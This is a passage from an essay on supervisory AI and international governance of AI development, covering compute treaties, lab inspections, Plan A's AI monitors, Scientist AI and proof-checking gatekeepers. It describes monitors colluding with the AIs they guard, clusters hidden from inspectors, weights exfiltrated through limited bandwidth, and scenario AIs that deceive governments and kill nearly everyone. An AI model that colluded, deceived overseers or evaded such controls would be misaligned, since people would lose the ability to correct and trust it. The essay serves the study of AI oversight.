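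Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI programs classify what the wearer is doing and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who can ask for an explanation or send the police. Encryption would offer no protection, because the cameras could see the wearer's screen. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year.

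The greater harm would be to people's freedom. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He acknowledges that such a system could also help despots, and he does not say whether it would be worth having. He considers the hypothesis itself an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Governments cannot safely wait for proof, because the system would take many years to build and a dangerous discovery posted online might leave them only hours or days to respond.

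The argument covers AI only if the ingredients of a dangerous system are as common as glass. For rarer ingredients, Bostrom recommends narrower measures. For example, a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a DNA synthesizer. He would also discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, which could let a bomb-maker use less energy and a smaller plant. Governments could apply both ideas to AI by monitoring the supply of chips and discouraging research that reduces the number of chips a dangerous project needs.

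### Watching the chips

Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to make. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that relies on this. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. The rules depend on how many floating-point operations (FLOP), or elementary calculations, a training run uses:

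- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must first submit their code and data. US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques from an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, although officials could make exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars.
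- Further training of an existing model is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

The ban starts below the amount of compute used to train state-of-the-art models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the leading models in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models but could not train another with that much compute.

The draft also restricts who may hold chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to be in a registered and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the two main thresholds, and comment on how hard each would be to find:

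| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Uncertain |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |

The weakness in detection is that a cluster of around 1,000 chips might stay hidden for the 12 days it needs to complete an illegal training run at the threshold. The chips may already be available, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. But a single run at the threshold would use less computing power than DeepSeek-V3 did. A run 100 times larger would take the same cluster more than three years, giving investigators much longer to find it.

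Large clusters are much easier to detect than small ones because they use far more electricity. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, along with power lines that satellites can see. Sixteen need about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. To find small clusters, investigators would have to rely on sales records, undercover purchases, interviews with technicians, and whistleblowers. The draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. New chips are easier to track than old ones because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

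If one country suspected another of hiding a cluster, it could request an inspection on 24 hours' notice. But the draft requires both the United States and China to agree, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious but would not reveal what was in the building.

### Inspecting a laboratory from inside

Counting chips shows how much computing power a laboratory has, but not how the laboratory uses it. To find out, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question employees, examine the hardware, and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of computer use, but not change anything. Most AI companies already record employees' screens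 and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments, so much of the equipment is in place.

Inspectors with this much access could enforce rules that can't be enforced just by counting chips. To prevent AI systems from doing AI research on their own, inspectors would first check whether the jobs that use the most computing power are meant to make models more capable. They could limit how long an AI agent works without supervision, and stop agents from starting training runs themselves. They could also examine the exercises used to train a model further, allowing those that teach it to resist misuse and forbidding those that make it much more capable in general.

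The rules on AI research fill a gap in the MIRI draft, whose monitoring mainly covers training. Scher and colleagues thought this was enough because it was not obvious that ordinary use of the models of August 2025 could do much to advance superintelligence. That reasoning is less reassuring now that coding agents help build their successors. An approved model in a registered data centre could do forbidden research without anyone starting a large training run.

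One objection is that no country would expose its companies' secrets to a rival. The AI Frontiers commentary replies that spies, hackers and departing employees already carry these secrets out, so inspectors would add little to the loss. This may be true of research ideas, but a company might still lose much by giving a competitor's government systematic, continuous access to everything. Another objection is that inspectors see only the laboratories they know about. The commentary proposes comparing chip makers' sales records with the chips in declared projects, and using satellite images and electricity records as a further check.

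The commentary also compares the task to nuclear disarmament, for which American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. The precedent shows that hostile governments can tolerate intrusive inspections. It is weaker evidence that inspections of AI research would work, because inspectors would have to understand work logs rather than just count warheads. A researcher could disguise a forbidden experiment by describing it as a routine test, and an inspector would need to know the field well to notice.

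### Which steps need people?

Software could do much of the routine work, such as measuring power, heat and network traffic at a data centre, matching serial numbers against sales records, and rerunning a declared computation to check the declared result. Slow cables between chips would let a data centre answer users' questions but not train a large model, because with the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. AI agents could search a company's records and report possible violations to the inspectors. AI Frontiers would allow inspectors to use the company's own agents for this, but the company could tamper with them to hide violations, so outside agents would be safer.

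Eventually, chips might report how their owners use them, or work only with permission. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop sufficiently secure versions, and longer to install them. Until then, inspectors would have to be present at the data centres or confirm that the chips are switched off.

People would also have to search unregistered buildings, interview researchers, earn whistleblowers' trust and approve the medium-sized training runs. Some of this work is hard to automate, and some requires a person because neither government would trust a program that the other might have altered. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, still sends inspectors even though it has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world.

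As written, both proposals describe human agencies with good tools. The MIRI draft allows for chips that can be disabled remotely, but it gives that power to the governments in charge. If officials let the detector disable chips automatically, the system would become a supervisory AI much like Turchin's AI Police. Whether that would be wise depends heavily on how often the detector is wrong.

### False alarms

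Nobody has measured how accurate such a detector would be, so the following figures are only an illustration. Suppose there are 10,000 large computing projects in a year, of which five are forbidden. A detector catches 99 percent of the forbidden projects and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It will then raise

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 9,995 ≈ 4.95 + 99.95 ≈ 105

alarms, of which about five are real. Any given alarm has less than a 5 percent chance of being correct, even though the detector sounds extremely accurate, because harmless projects vastly outnumber forbidden ones.

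Human investigators could probably handle 105 cases a year if most were at registered sites. They would have more trouble with undeclared sites, since the MIRI draft normally limits short-notice inspections to 20 a year in each country. A detector that automatically cut the power would shut down about 100 harmless projects a year to stop five forbidden ones. The owners would complain, and governments would be under pressure to make the detector less sensitive.

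A second, independent check with the same error rates would reduce the alarms to about five real ones and one false one. But most of this gain disappears if the two checks share a weakness, for instance if both misclassify an unusual kind of weather simulation as AI training.

The detector would also miss one forbidden project in a hundred. With five attempts a year, that is one miss every 20 years on average, or ten during Goertzel's 200-year mandate. The real miss rate could be higher, because developers would study the detector and change their methods.

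False alarms would be a much bigger problem for Bostrom's system. If the same detector watched eight billion people, 8,000 of them plotters, it would wrongly flag about 80 million, or 10,000 innocent people for every plotter it caught. To reduce that to 100 innocent people per plotter, it could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000, and it would still miss 80 plotters. Watching chips is more practical than watching everyone partly because there are far fewer things to watch.

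### A shrinking threshold

That advantage could be temporary, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer calculations. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the requirement falls by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, in five years, to about 4 × 10²² FLOP. If they become six times as efficient each year, it falls by a factor of 7,776, to about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

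Under the MIRI draft's thresholds, this training run would be illegal today. In five years, at the slower rate, it would need only the inspectors' approval, and at the faster rate it would need no approval. Anyone may own 16 H100s without registering them. Those chips would take about 20 years to complete the run now, but in five years they would take about a month at the slower rate and less than a day at the faster one.

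Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about 3 times more efficient each year and that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3. At those rates, the same result would be about 900 times cheaper after five years. Monitors would therefore have to start with a low threshold or keep lowering it.

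The rate at which algorithms become more efficient is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that estimates efficiency grows by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a more direct test based on newer models that match older ones with less computing power. The results ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but the researchers had little data and consider the method quite unreliable.

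Algorithmic progress may not happen at a steady yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers. The gains also depended on how much computing power a model used, so a rate estimated from the largest models may not apply to a small hidden cluster. The total gain was about 3,360-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold over ten years. Spread evenly over ten years, though, the two estimates are fairly close, at 2.3 and 2.7 times a year.

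Sudden gains are harder for a supervisor to deal with than steady ones. If the computing requirement fell by the same factor every year, officials could lower the registration threshold on a schedule. But a single invention could make clusters below the threshold dangerous, and officials might learn of it only after somebody had used it.

A lower threshold also means more false alarms. If it brought a million projects under supervision instead of 10,000, and only five were forbidden, as before, the detector in the first illustration would raise about 10,000 false alarms a year. If the threshold fell far enough to include home computers, a supervisor that monitored chips would come close to monitoring everyone.

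### Dangerous research and large research

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as hardware. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, they expect any monitoring system short of a draconian one to last only a few years. Their draft covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered computers, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and more efficient chips. A special office would decide which of this work to ban and which to monitor. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

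Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and report a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could plausibly keep in touch with that many. But millions of people know the basics of AI, and Scher and colleagues admit that an attempt at a wholly new approach might involve only a few researchers with ordinary computers.

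Even with full access to a laboratory, an inspector would have to decide whether the work is dangerous. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computing power instead. Inspectors can measure the size of a training run, but not of a research idea. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any unauthorised development beyond the limits would also be presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove it.

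Suppose a hospital team finds a way to train a diagnostic model on a tenth of the usual data. The draft permits medical research, but it restricts methods that greatly reduce the computing power needed for general-purpose AI. The hospital's method is restricted if it also works for language models, and the inspector may have to judge whether it does before anyone has tested it on one.

To detect forbidden development, a supervisor needs a theory of what makes AI dangerous, because different theories require different evidence. If danger comes mainly from scale, the supervisor only needs to track how much computation developers use. If it comes from AI systems that do AI research, the supervisor should monitor what approved models do inside laboratories. If it comes from training that rewards an AI for reaching its goal by any available means, the supervisor should examine the training exercises,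 even for fairly small models. And if some undiscovered approach needs very little computing power, the supervisor has to monitor people and ideas. A supervisor that relied on the wrong theory could enforce all its rules and still miss a dangerous project.

AI Frontiers suggests measuring how much more capable a model has become and blocking its release if the gain is too large, which requires less theory. This works for gradual improvements in abilities that someone thought to test. But the model already exists when it is tested, and blocking its release does not help if it is already dangerous inside the laboratory.

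The MIRI draft's list of approved techniques is more cautious, because inspectors can refuse a new method without showing that it is dangerous. The list will also block many harmless methods that aren't yet known to be safe. The draft lets officials test newly trained models and revise the rules as they learn. But the rules would be crudest at the beginning, because researchers would still lack a good theory of what makes AI dangerous. Giving them time to find one is one of the main purposes the delay is meant to serve.

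Goertzel would let an AI more intelligent than the researchers judge whether development is forbidden. People without a theory of their own could not check its judgements, so they would have to close whichever laboratories it named.

Explaining the verdicts also carries a risk. In Bostrom's story of the easy nuclear bomb, the physicist who discovers the method wants his colleagues to stop publishing related work. Few will listen unless he tells them why, but telling them spreads the secret. Officials who ban a line of AI research would face the same choice. A list of approved techniques reveals less than a list of forbidden ones, but researchers will ask why their proposals were rejected, and a truthful answer could reveal which ideas are worth pursuing in secret.

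## How much supervision do recent plans give to AI systems?

Goertzel's AI Nanny would find forbidden projects, judge them and shut them down. In most plans published in 2025 and 2026, people and institutions keep the power to permit or stop AI development, while AI systems do particular tasks, such as searching records or watching other AI systems for signs of misbehaviour.

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues leaves the decisions to inspectors and governments. They concede that it would mean giving up the American lead in AI, might leak sensitive information, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they consider a race to superintelligence riskier.

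*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) applies the same approach to a single project. The project's staff would have to report at regular intervals, whenever training passed a set amount of compute, and whenever a model showed a worrying ability. Technical staff or leaders could call an emergency pause, a board would have binding authority, and nobody could start the next stage of development without making a case that it was safe. Software could trigger some of the reports, but it would not overrule anyone. The rules would bind only the project that adopted them, so they would not stop a competitor.

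### The deal in Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed of these plans. It describes year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the team puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

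Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, summarises it unofficially in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The main steps are:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and find nearly all the existing ones.
2. They move the chips into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing.
3. They set a ceiling on how capable AI may become and raise it together. Existing companies continue to train and sell models below the ceiling.
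4. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches the best human experts, and use it for alignment research.
5. Around 2040, if they are very confident that AI is aligned, they give it some of the powers of government.

Under the plan, each country regulates its own companies, and everyone else can check that it does. There is no global regulator. Kokotajlo compares this to cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials who distrusted one another were in constant contact about a shared problem.

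A breakdown of the deal becomes more dangerous over time because the number of chips keeps growing. Kokotajlo expects that a race restarted after some years might use 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before. The plan would therefore put new data centres where the rival country can destroy them, with Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction". Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign states with their own interests, and that making both sides vulnerable does not necessarily make a deal stable.

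### Limits on automated AI research

To prevent an intelligence explosion, Plan A keeps automated AI research apart from all other uses of AI. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the plan's supplements, describes two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres only run approved models for customers. Research data centres can also train new ones. The rules for an AI system depend on its work:

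- Most commercial and private use, such as chatbots or legal advice, counts as lower risk. It takes place in the inference data centres, and some of it leaves no stored record.
- Designing robots or chip-making equipment, or doing research that could help someone engineer a pandemic, counts as high risk. It also takes place there, but the operators must log what the AI does.
- AI research counts as an extreme risk. An AI may do it only in a research data centre, under controls designed for an AI that might be untrustworthy.

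The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes another rule from the scenario, that publicly released AIs "should be bad at AI research".

Regulators would also hold back the invention of better algorithms, so most of the growth in capability would come from adding chips. According to a reply attached to *Additional research for Plan A*, this is because better algorithms spread to hidden projects and make them more capable, whereas chips added to a monitored data centre do not help them. If the policy worked, it would also slow the fall in the compute needed for a dangerous training run.

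Kokotajlo suggests a simpler rule that governments could adopt sooner. Companies would have to use, for example, 80 percent of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research. Inspectors could measure that ratio without judging any research idea. But unless officials could tell alignment research apart from research that makes models more capable, the rule would restrict both equally.

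### Publishing the research

Companies would also have to publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments, under a policy called total research transparency. They would not publish model weights, the numbers a network learns in training, because a hidden project with a copy of the weights would have a finished model.

The supplement compares this with two more secretive arrangements and estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under each:

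| Arrangement | Who can examine the research | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors at a secure site, who release edited reports | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send information out | About 14% |

The authors call these figures very rough guesses and say they are not security experts. They accept the extra leakage because they worry more about bad regulation than about hidden projects. If the research stayed secret, officials would have to ask the companies' own employees how to regulate the companies. If it were public, academics and rival companies could look for mistakes, and anyone cheating could not predict everything they would check.

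Publication should also weaken the incentive to do risky research. Many researchers think current models are safer because they do much of their reasoning in readable text. A company might gain an advantage by switching to reasoning that people cannot read, but it would have less reason to develop the method if rivals could copy it at once. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that whoever moves first still gains something. Another reported that Romeo Dean, a co-author, had accepted in a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress must come from regulation.

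One reader made a more basic complaint. This reader expects researchers to discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman even on modest hardware, and if the researchers had to publish the algorithm, anyone could use it. The reader would therefore restrict advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances, as governments do for nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo answered that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, though he was open to restrictions if there were political will for them. Another participant noted that even under secrecy, both governments would have the algorithm, and each could run it without the other knowing. If such an algorithm exists, neither publication nor secrecy would keep it under control, although secrecy might delay its spread.

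The supplement admits that transparency could discourage companies from testing their models for misbehaviour, because they could not hide embarrassing results.

To protect the weights, a research data centre would send out only about one megabyte a second, and all of it would go into a public archive. A thief who had the whole connection could send out one terabyte in about 12 days, or some 630 terabytes in 20 years, so Alexander's claim that smuggling a model out would take decades is true only of an enormous model. A smaller model would be safe only if somebody noticed the theft in the published traffic.

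### What the AI systems would do

By the mid-2030s, Plan A has millions or even billions of expert-level AIs at work, far too many for people to watch. AI systems therefore do much of the supervision:

| Task | What the AI examines | Who makes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding other AIs | Everything they do in the data centres | Human monitors, who receive the suspicious cases |
| Searching research records | Code, prompts and the AIs' written reasoning | Regulators, who may use the reports that anyone can request |
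| Screening users | Requests to the models on sale | The software, which can refuse a request by itself |
| Forecasting | The likely results of a policy | Voters and politicians |

The guards come closest to being supervisory AI. They would come from different companies and countries than the AIs they watch, so a fault in one company's models would be less likely to affect both a guard and the AI it watches. Humans and deliberately misaligned AIs would test the guards by trying to get past them.

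Human monitors could overrule a guard's false alarms but would not learn of actions it wrongly failed to report, so in practice the guards would decide which actions people saw. If a billion AIs each took 1,000 actions a day and the guards reported one action in a million, people would still receive a million cases a day and would have to let AI sort most of those as well.

The supervising AIs might also collude with the AIs they watch. In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one reader thought that misaligned AIs could design a superintelligence together if a data centre contained no aligned ones, but doubted that any one trick would get past models from every company. Another, Mitchell Porter, expects people to lose control of millions of highly intelligent agents however much regulation there is. Someone replying on the authors' behalf argued that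 nobody could easily build a superintelligence, because legal AI research would be open to everyone and illegal research would be short of chips. This addresses the danger of a secret superintelligence, but Porter was also worried about the AIs that people had deliberately put to work.

Alexander concedes that none of these controls would hold a superintelligence, which is why the plan pauses before anyone builds one. The plan also depends on reliable lie detectors. In the scenario, these work on AIs by 2037, about two years after the pause begins. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, puts the chance that the detectors will be ready in time at about 70 percent. The reviewer adds that they might not catch an AI that sincerely but wrongly believes it is aligned.

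The plan lets governments overrule any of the AI systems until about 2040. It then gives aligned AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents and party leaders would still make everyday policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse an order to launch them. The AIs would hold some of the powers that Goertzel intended for the AI Nanny, but only after researchers had solved alignment.

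### Would governments make the deal work?

*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A lets each country see and destroy the other's computers but has no procedure for deciding what to forbid. In a 2031 episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after their release. This would undermine safety tests, which examine a model before its release. Chinese regulators see no problem, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until both countries agree to one.

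The essay points out that international agreements are usually meant to replace that kind of bargaining with rules. A dispute is also more dangerous when each side can wreck the other's economy. Radar gives a fairly clear signal that nuclear missiles are coming, but the signal that an AI project has become dangerous might be a majority opinion among experts who often disagree.

Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. He thinks transparency combined with case-by-case negotiation is a significant improvement on the status quo. He may well be right, but a government would be exposing its economy to a rival and would want to know beforehand how disputes would end. AI monitors could give both presidents the same facts, but the presidents would still have to agree on how much risk to accept.

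Officials might also ignore what the monitors find. In several of the plan's own failure scenarios, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies or approve a safety case because they want the project to succeed.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined how slow regulation might be. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method, and other companies copy it. The responsible American agency has 200 employees, 50 of whom joined because they worry about a floating data centre harming fish. By the time the agency has evidence that the method makes models more deceptive, months have passed and the president is busy with a war. The reader doubted that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, or that AI assistants would fix the agency's dysfunction. If officials under the plan are much slower than the companies,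 they will be tempted to let the AI systems decide.

China might not want the deal. *Is it Actually a Deal?* estimates that American models are about eight months ahead, but notes that China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and many other technologies. China may not believe that a few months' lag in AI threatens its survival. Kokotajlo agreed that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but said that the United States would have more reason to sign if China caught up. Mowshowitz thinks a deal would be difficult if China insisted on equality and the United States insisted on staying ahead, though he notes that other agreements looked impossible until governments signed them.

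China could also sign the deal and then cheat. The authors estimate that a well-run Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power. Their median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly 94,000 times as much as the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered. They still give a hidden project only about a 10 percent chance of developing AI that outperforms top experts by 2040 without anyone noticing. They think the deal itself is about 50 percent likely to collapse or become much weaker by then.

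A commenter on the AI Futures Project's site questions whether the 10 percent figure would deter China. The commenter argues that China could benefit from slowing the United States even if its own hidden project never succeeds, so cheating makes sense unless the penalty for being caught is high enough.

### What would the monitors see?

Governments could monitor AI research without reading private conversations, but Plan A would let them do both. They could install equipment that reads the data passing through the inference data centres. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this would let governments watch almost everything businesses, engineers and politicians do once they rely on AI for most of their work.

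The plan allows some use without stored records, but only for weaker models and only up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million H100-equivalents could run with partial protection from record-keeping, and 100 billion with none. If all three limits were reached, only about one part in a million of the computing power would have full protection. The plan also bans advanced open-weight models, which people could otherwise run on their own computers.

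Kokotajlo answered that the plan would still work without that ban and with a much larger private share. He also argued that the alternatives would be worse for privacy, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. Another reader pointed out that governments can already demand many records from AI companies. The critics replied that companies now hand over records when legally required, whereas the plan would give governments direct physical access. A country could also keep the monitoring and drop the privacy rules, since the deal has no penalty for doing so.

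### Would a stricter halt need less AI?

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, describes the growing number of chips as "dry tinder". If the deal failed, developers could redirect them all to AI research at once, and the resulting intelligence explosion might be faster than it would have been without a deal. *Plan A by AI 2040* responds that safety depends more on what people know about alignment when the explosion begins than on how fast it is. It still treats the problem as serious, and calls for someone to work out a version of Plan A that limits chips and lets algorithms improve, which it says might also be easier to enforce.

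One reader would go further and destroy the factories that make advanced chips, along with many of the chips. A government can find a factory more easily than it can judge an algorithm, and the reader thinks that rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that 100,000 hidden chips would matter much more in a world that had given up most of its computers.

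The authors also describe a "Plan S", a nearly complete halt for an unspecified time, in which AI research becomes taboo and progress slows at least tenfold. They prefer Plan A partly because they expect any agreement to break down eventually and want to make progress on alignment before it does. *Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether a taboo would be enough and predicts that such a slowdown would require "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance". The reviewer therefore sees a window for starting the halt after AI becomes capable enough to enforce it but before AI becomes too dangerous to stop. This means Plan S faces the same dilemma as other supervisory AI.

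Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### Consensus-1, an AI that keeps a treaty

The same group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (April 2025), gives an AI much more authority. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. In both of the scenario's endings, the United States and China stop their arms race by replacing their superintelligent AIs with a single successor called Consensus-1. They replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1, so neither country keeps an AI that could oppose it.

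In the ending where developers race ahead, both countries' AIs are already misaligned. The AIs tell people that Consensus-1 will serve all humanity, but secretly design it to serve their own goals. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In the ending where the United States slows down and makes its AI safe, Consensus-1 does enforce the treaty. However, the Chinese AI is still misaligned and has secretly agreed to terms that favour the United States in return for a share of distant space, so the treaty differs from the one the Chinese government thinks it signed.

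These stories are not evidence of how such an AI would behave, but they illustrate a difficulty in using AI to design a neutral enforcer. Neither government can confirm that the design is fair without trusting the AIs that produced it. Plan A avoids this problem as long as many companies and countries keep their own AIs and human officials enforce the rules.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that could block dangerous actions without having any goals. One part proposes theories that might explain the available data. The other uses those theories to answer questions and gives each answer a probability. The system would explain and predict events without trying to bring any about.

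To guard an AI agent, the system would work in three steps. The agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the action is blocked if that probability is above a limit that people have set. The estimate takes every plausible theory into account:

P(harm) = Σ P(theory) × P(harm if the theory is true).

For example, suppose a theory with a 90 percent probability gives the action a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm, while a theory with a 10 percent probability gives it a 20 percent chance. The overall probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.1 percent. With a limit of 1 percent, the system blocks the action. A system that considered only the most likely theory would allow it.

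People decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept, and they can raise that limit if it blocks too much. The protection depends on the system having considered the theory that turns out to be true. It also needs reliable probabilities for disasters that have never happened, and nobody can check those probabilities against past cases.

This design supervises the actions of the agent it guards, not AI development in general. A laboratory could use it to assess whether a proposed training run is dangerous, but the system would then have to predict the behaviour of a model that does not yet exist. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the design. The 2025 paper is a research plan for a system that was not yet finished.

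### The gatekeeper

A gatekeeper would demand a proof, not just a probability estimate. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three components:

- A world model predicts mathematically how an AI's actions would affect its surroundings.
- A specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks a proof that the AI will stay within the specification if the world model is right.

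The Safeguarded AI programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set out to build such a gatekeeper, with Dalrymple as its first director. To safeguard an AI that controls an electricity grid, for example, engineers would first model the grid and specify the voltages and loads it can tolerate, with help from other AI systems. The controlling AI would then have to supply a proof that its plan keeps the grid within those limits. The gatekeeper would reject any plan whose proof failed, and would switch to a simpler, trusted controller if the grid behaved in ways the model did not predict.

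The AI that writes the proof can be much more capable than the program that checks it, because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. This makes the gatekeeper a promising way for a weak system to supervise a strong one. The specification may have to be very strict, though, since a one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure each hour adds up to about an 8 percent chance over ten years.

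The engineers can overrule the gatekeeper by changing the specification, and they can also get the specification wrong. A proof that the grid will stay within its limits does not cover an attack on the AI's computers if the world model leaves those computers out.

Like Scientist AI, a gatekeeper supervises one system. To supervise AI development, it would need a world model that included hidden laboratories and the people in them, and a specification of dangerous research, which nobody has yet. Either design could still be useful inside Plan A's research data centres, where officials could require every AI that does AI research to pass its actions through a gatekeeper or Scientist AI.

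### What the laboratories ask for and do

The companies that build the most capable AI have also asked for ways to slow down. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic called for the option to slow or pause development. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would then cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

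An embedded evaluator resembles the inspectors in Plan A but has less power if the company can ignore the evaluator's reports. None of the three steps requires an AI with authority over the companies.

AI already does some of the measuring inside laboratories. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, its AI model, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, but Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. Officials could use a measure like this to decide when to slow AI development, so bias in the ratings matters. If the models consistently overrate or underrate work by models like themselves, the figure could be wrong by a similar amount every month and still look reliable.

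Companies also use AI to monitor AI agents for misbehaviour, but developers report that this monitoring has limits. An evaluator who relies on it therefore has to check some of the work it did not flag.

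## Who would control the supervisor, and why should others trust it?

Suppose researchers in one country could build a supervisor that did exactly what they wanted. People elsewhere would still need to know what the researchers wanted, and what whoever took over from them would want. Trusting a supervisory AI therefore means trusting three things:

- Reliability: the system does what its makers intend.
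- Honesty: the makers intend what they say they intend.
- Durability: the system stays reliable and the people in charge stay honest.

Building a supervisor that reliably does what its makers intend is the alignment problem. Solving it does not ensure that the makers are honest. If they are dishonest, a reliable supervisor could be worse for everyone else than a faulty one, because it would carry out their plans competently.

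It is hard to promise that no one will abuse control of a supervisor over a long mandate. If a new person took charge of the AI Nanny every eight years, 25 people would hold the post during the 200 years in Goertzel's proposal. If each had a 2 percent chance of abusing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40 percent.

### Alone or together

When a critic said that an AI Nanny would require a world government, Goertzel answered that it would, "sort of". He thought it could conceivably be installed either by one party acting alone or through cooperation among the most powerful governments, and that the world was already moving toward greater unity, in fits and starts.

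If one party builds a supervisor alone, everyone else has to trust that it is honest. Governments that build one together can at least check one another's work before they switch it on. But their agreement does not protect anyone outside the group. If the United States and China installed a supervisor jointly, Brazil and Nigeria would have little more reason to trust it than if either power had acted alone, because the United States and China might have agreed to share control of everyone else.

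### Pivotal acts

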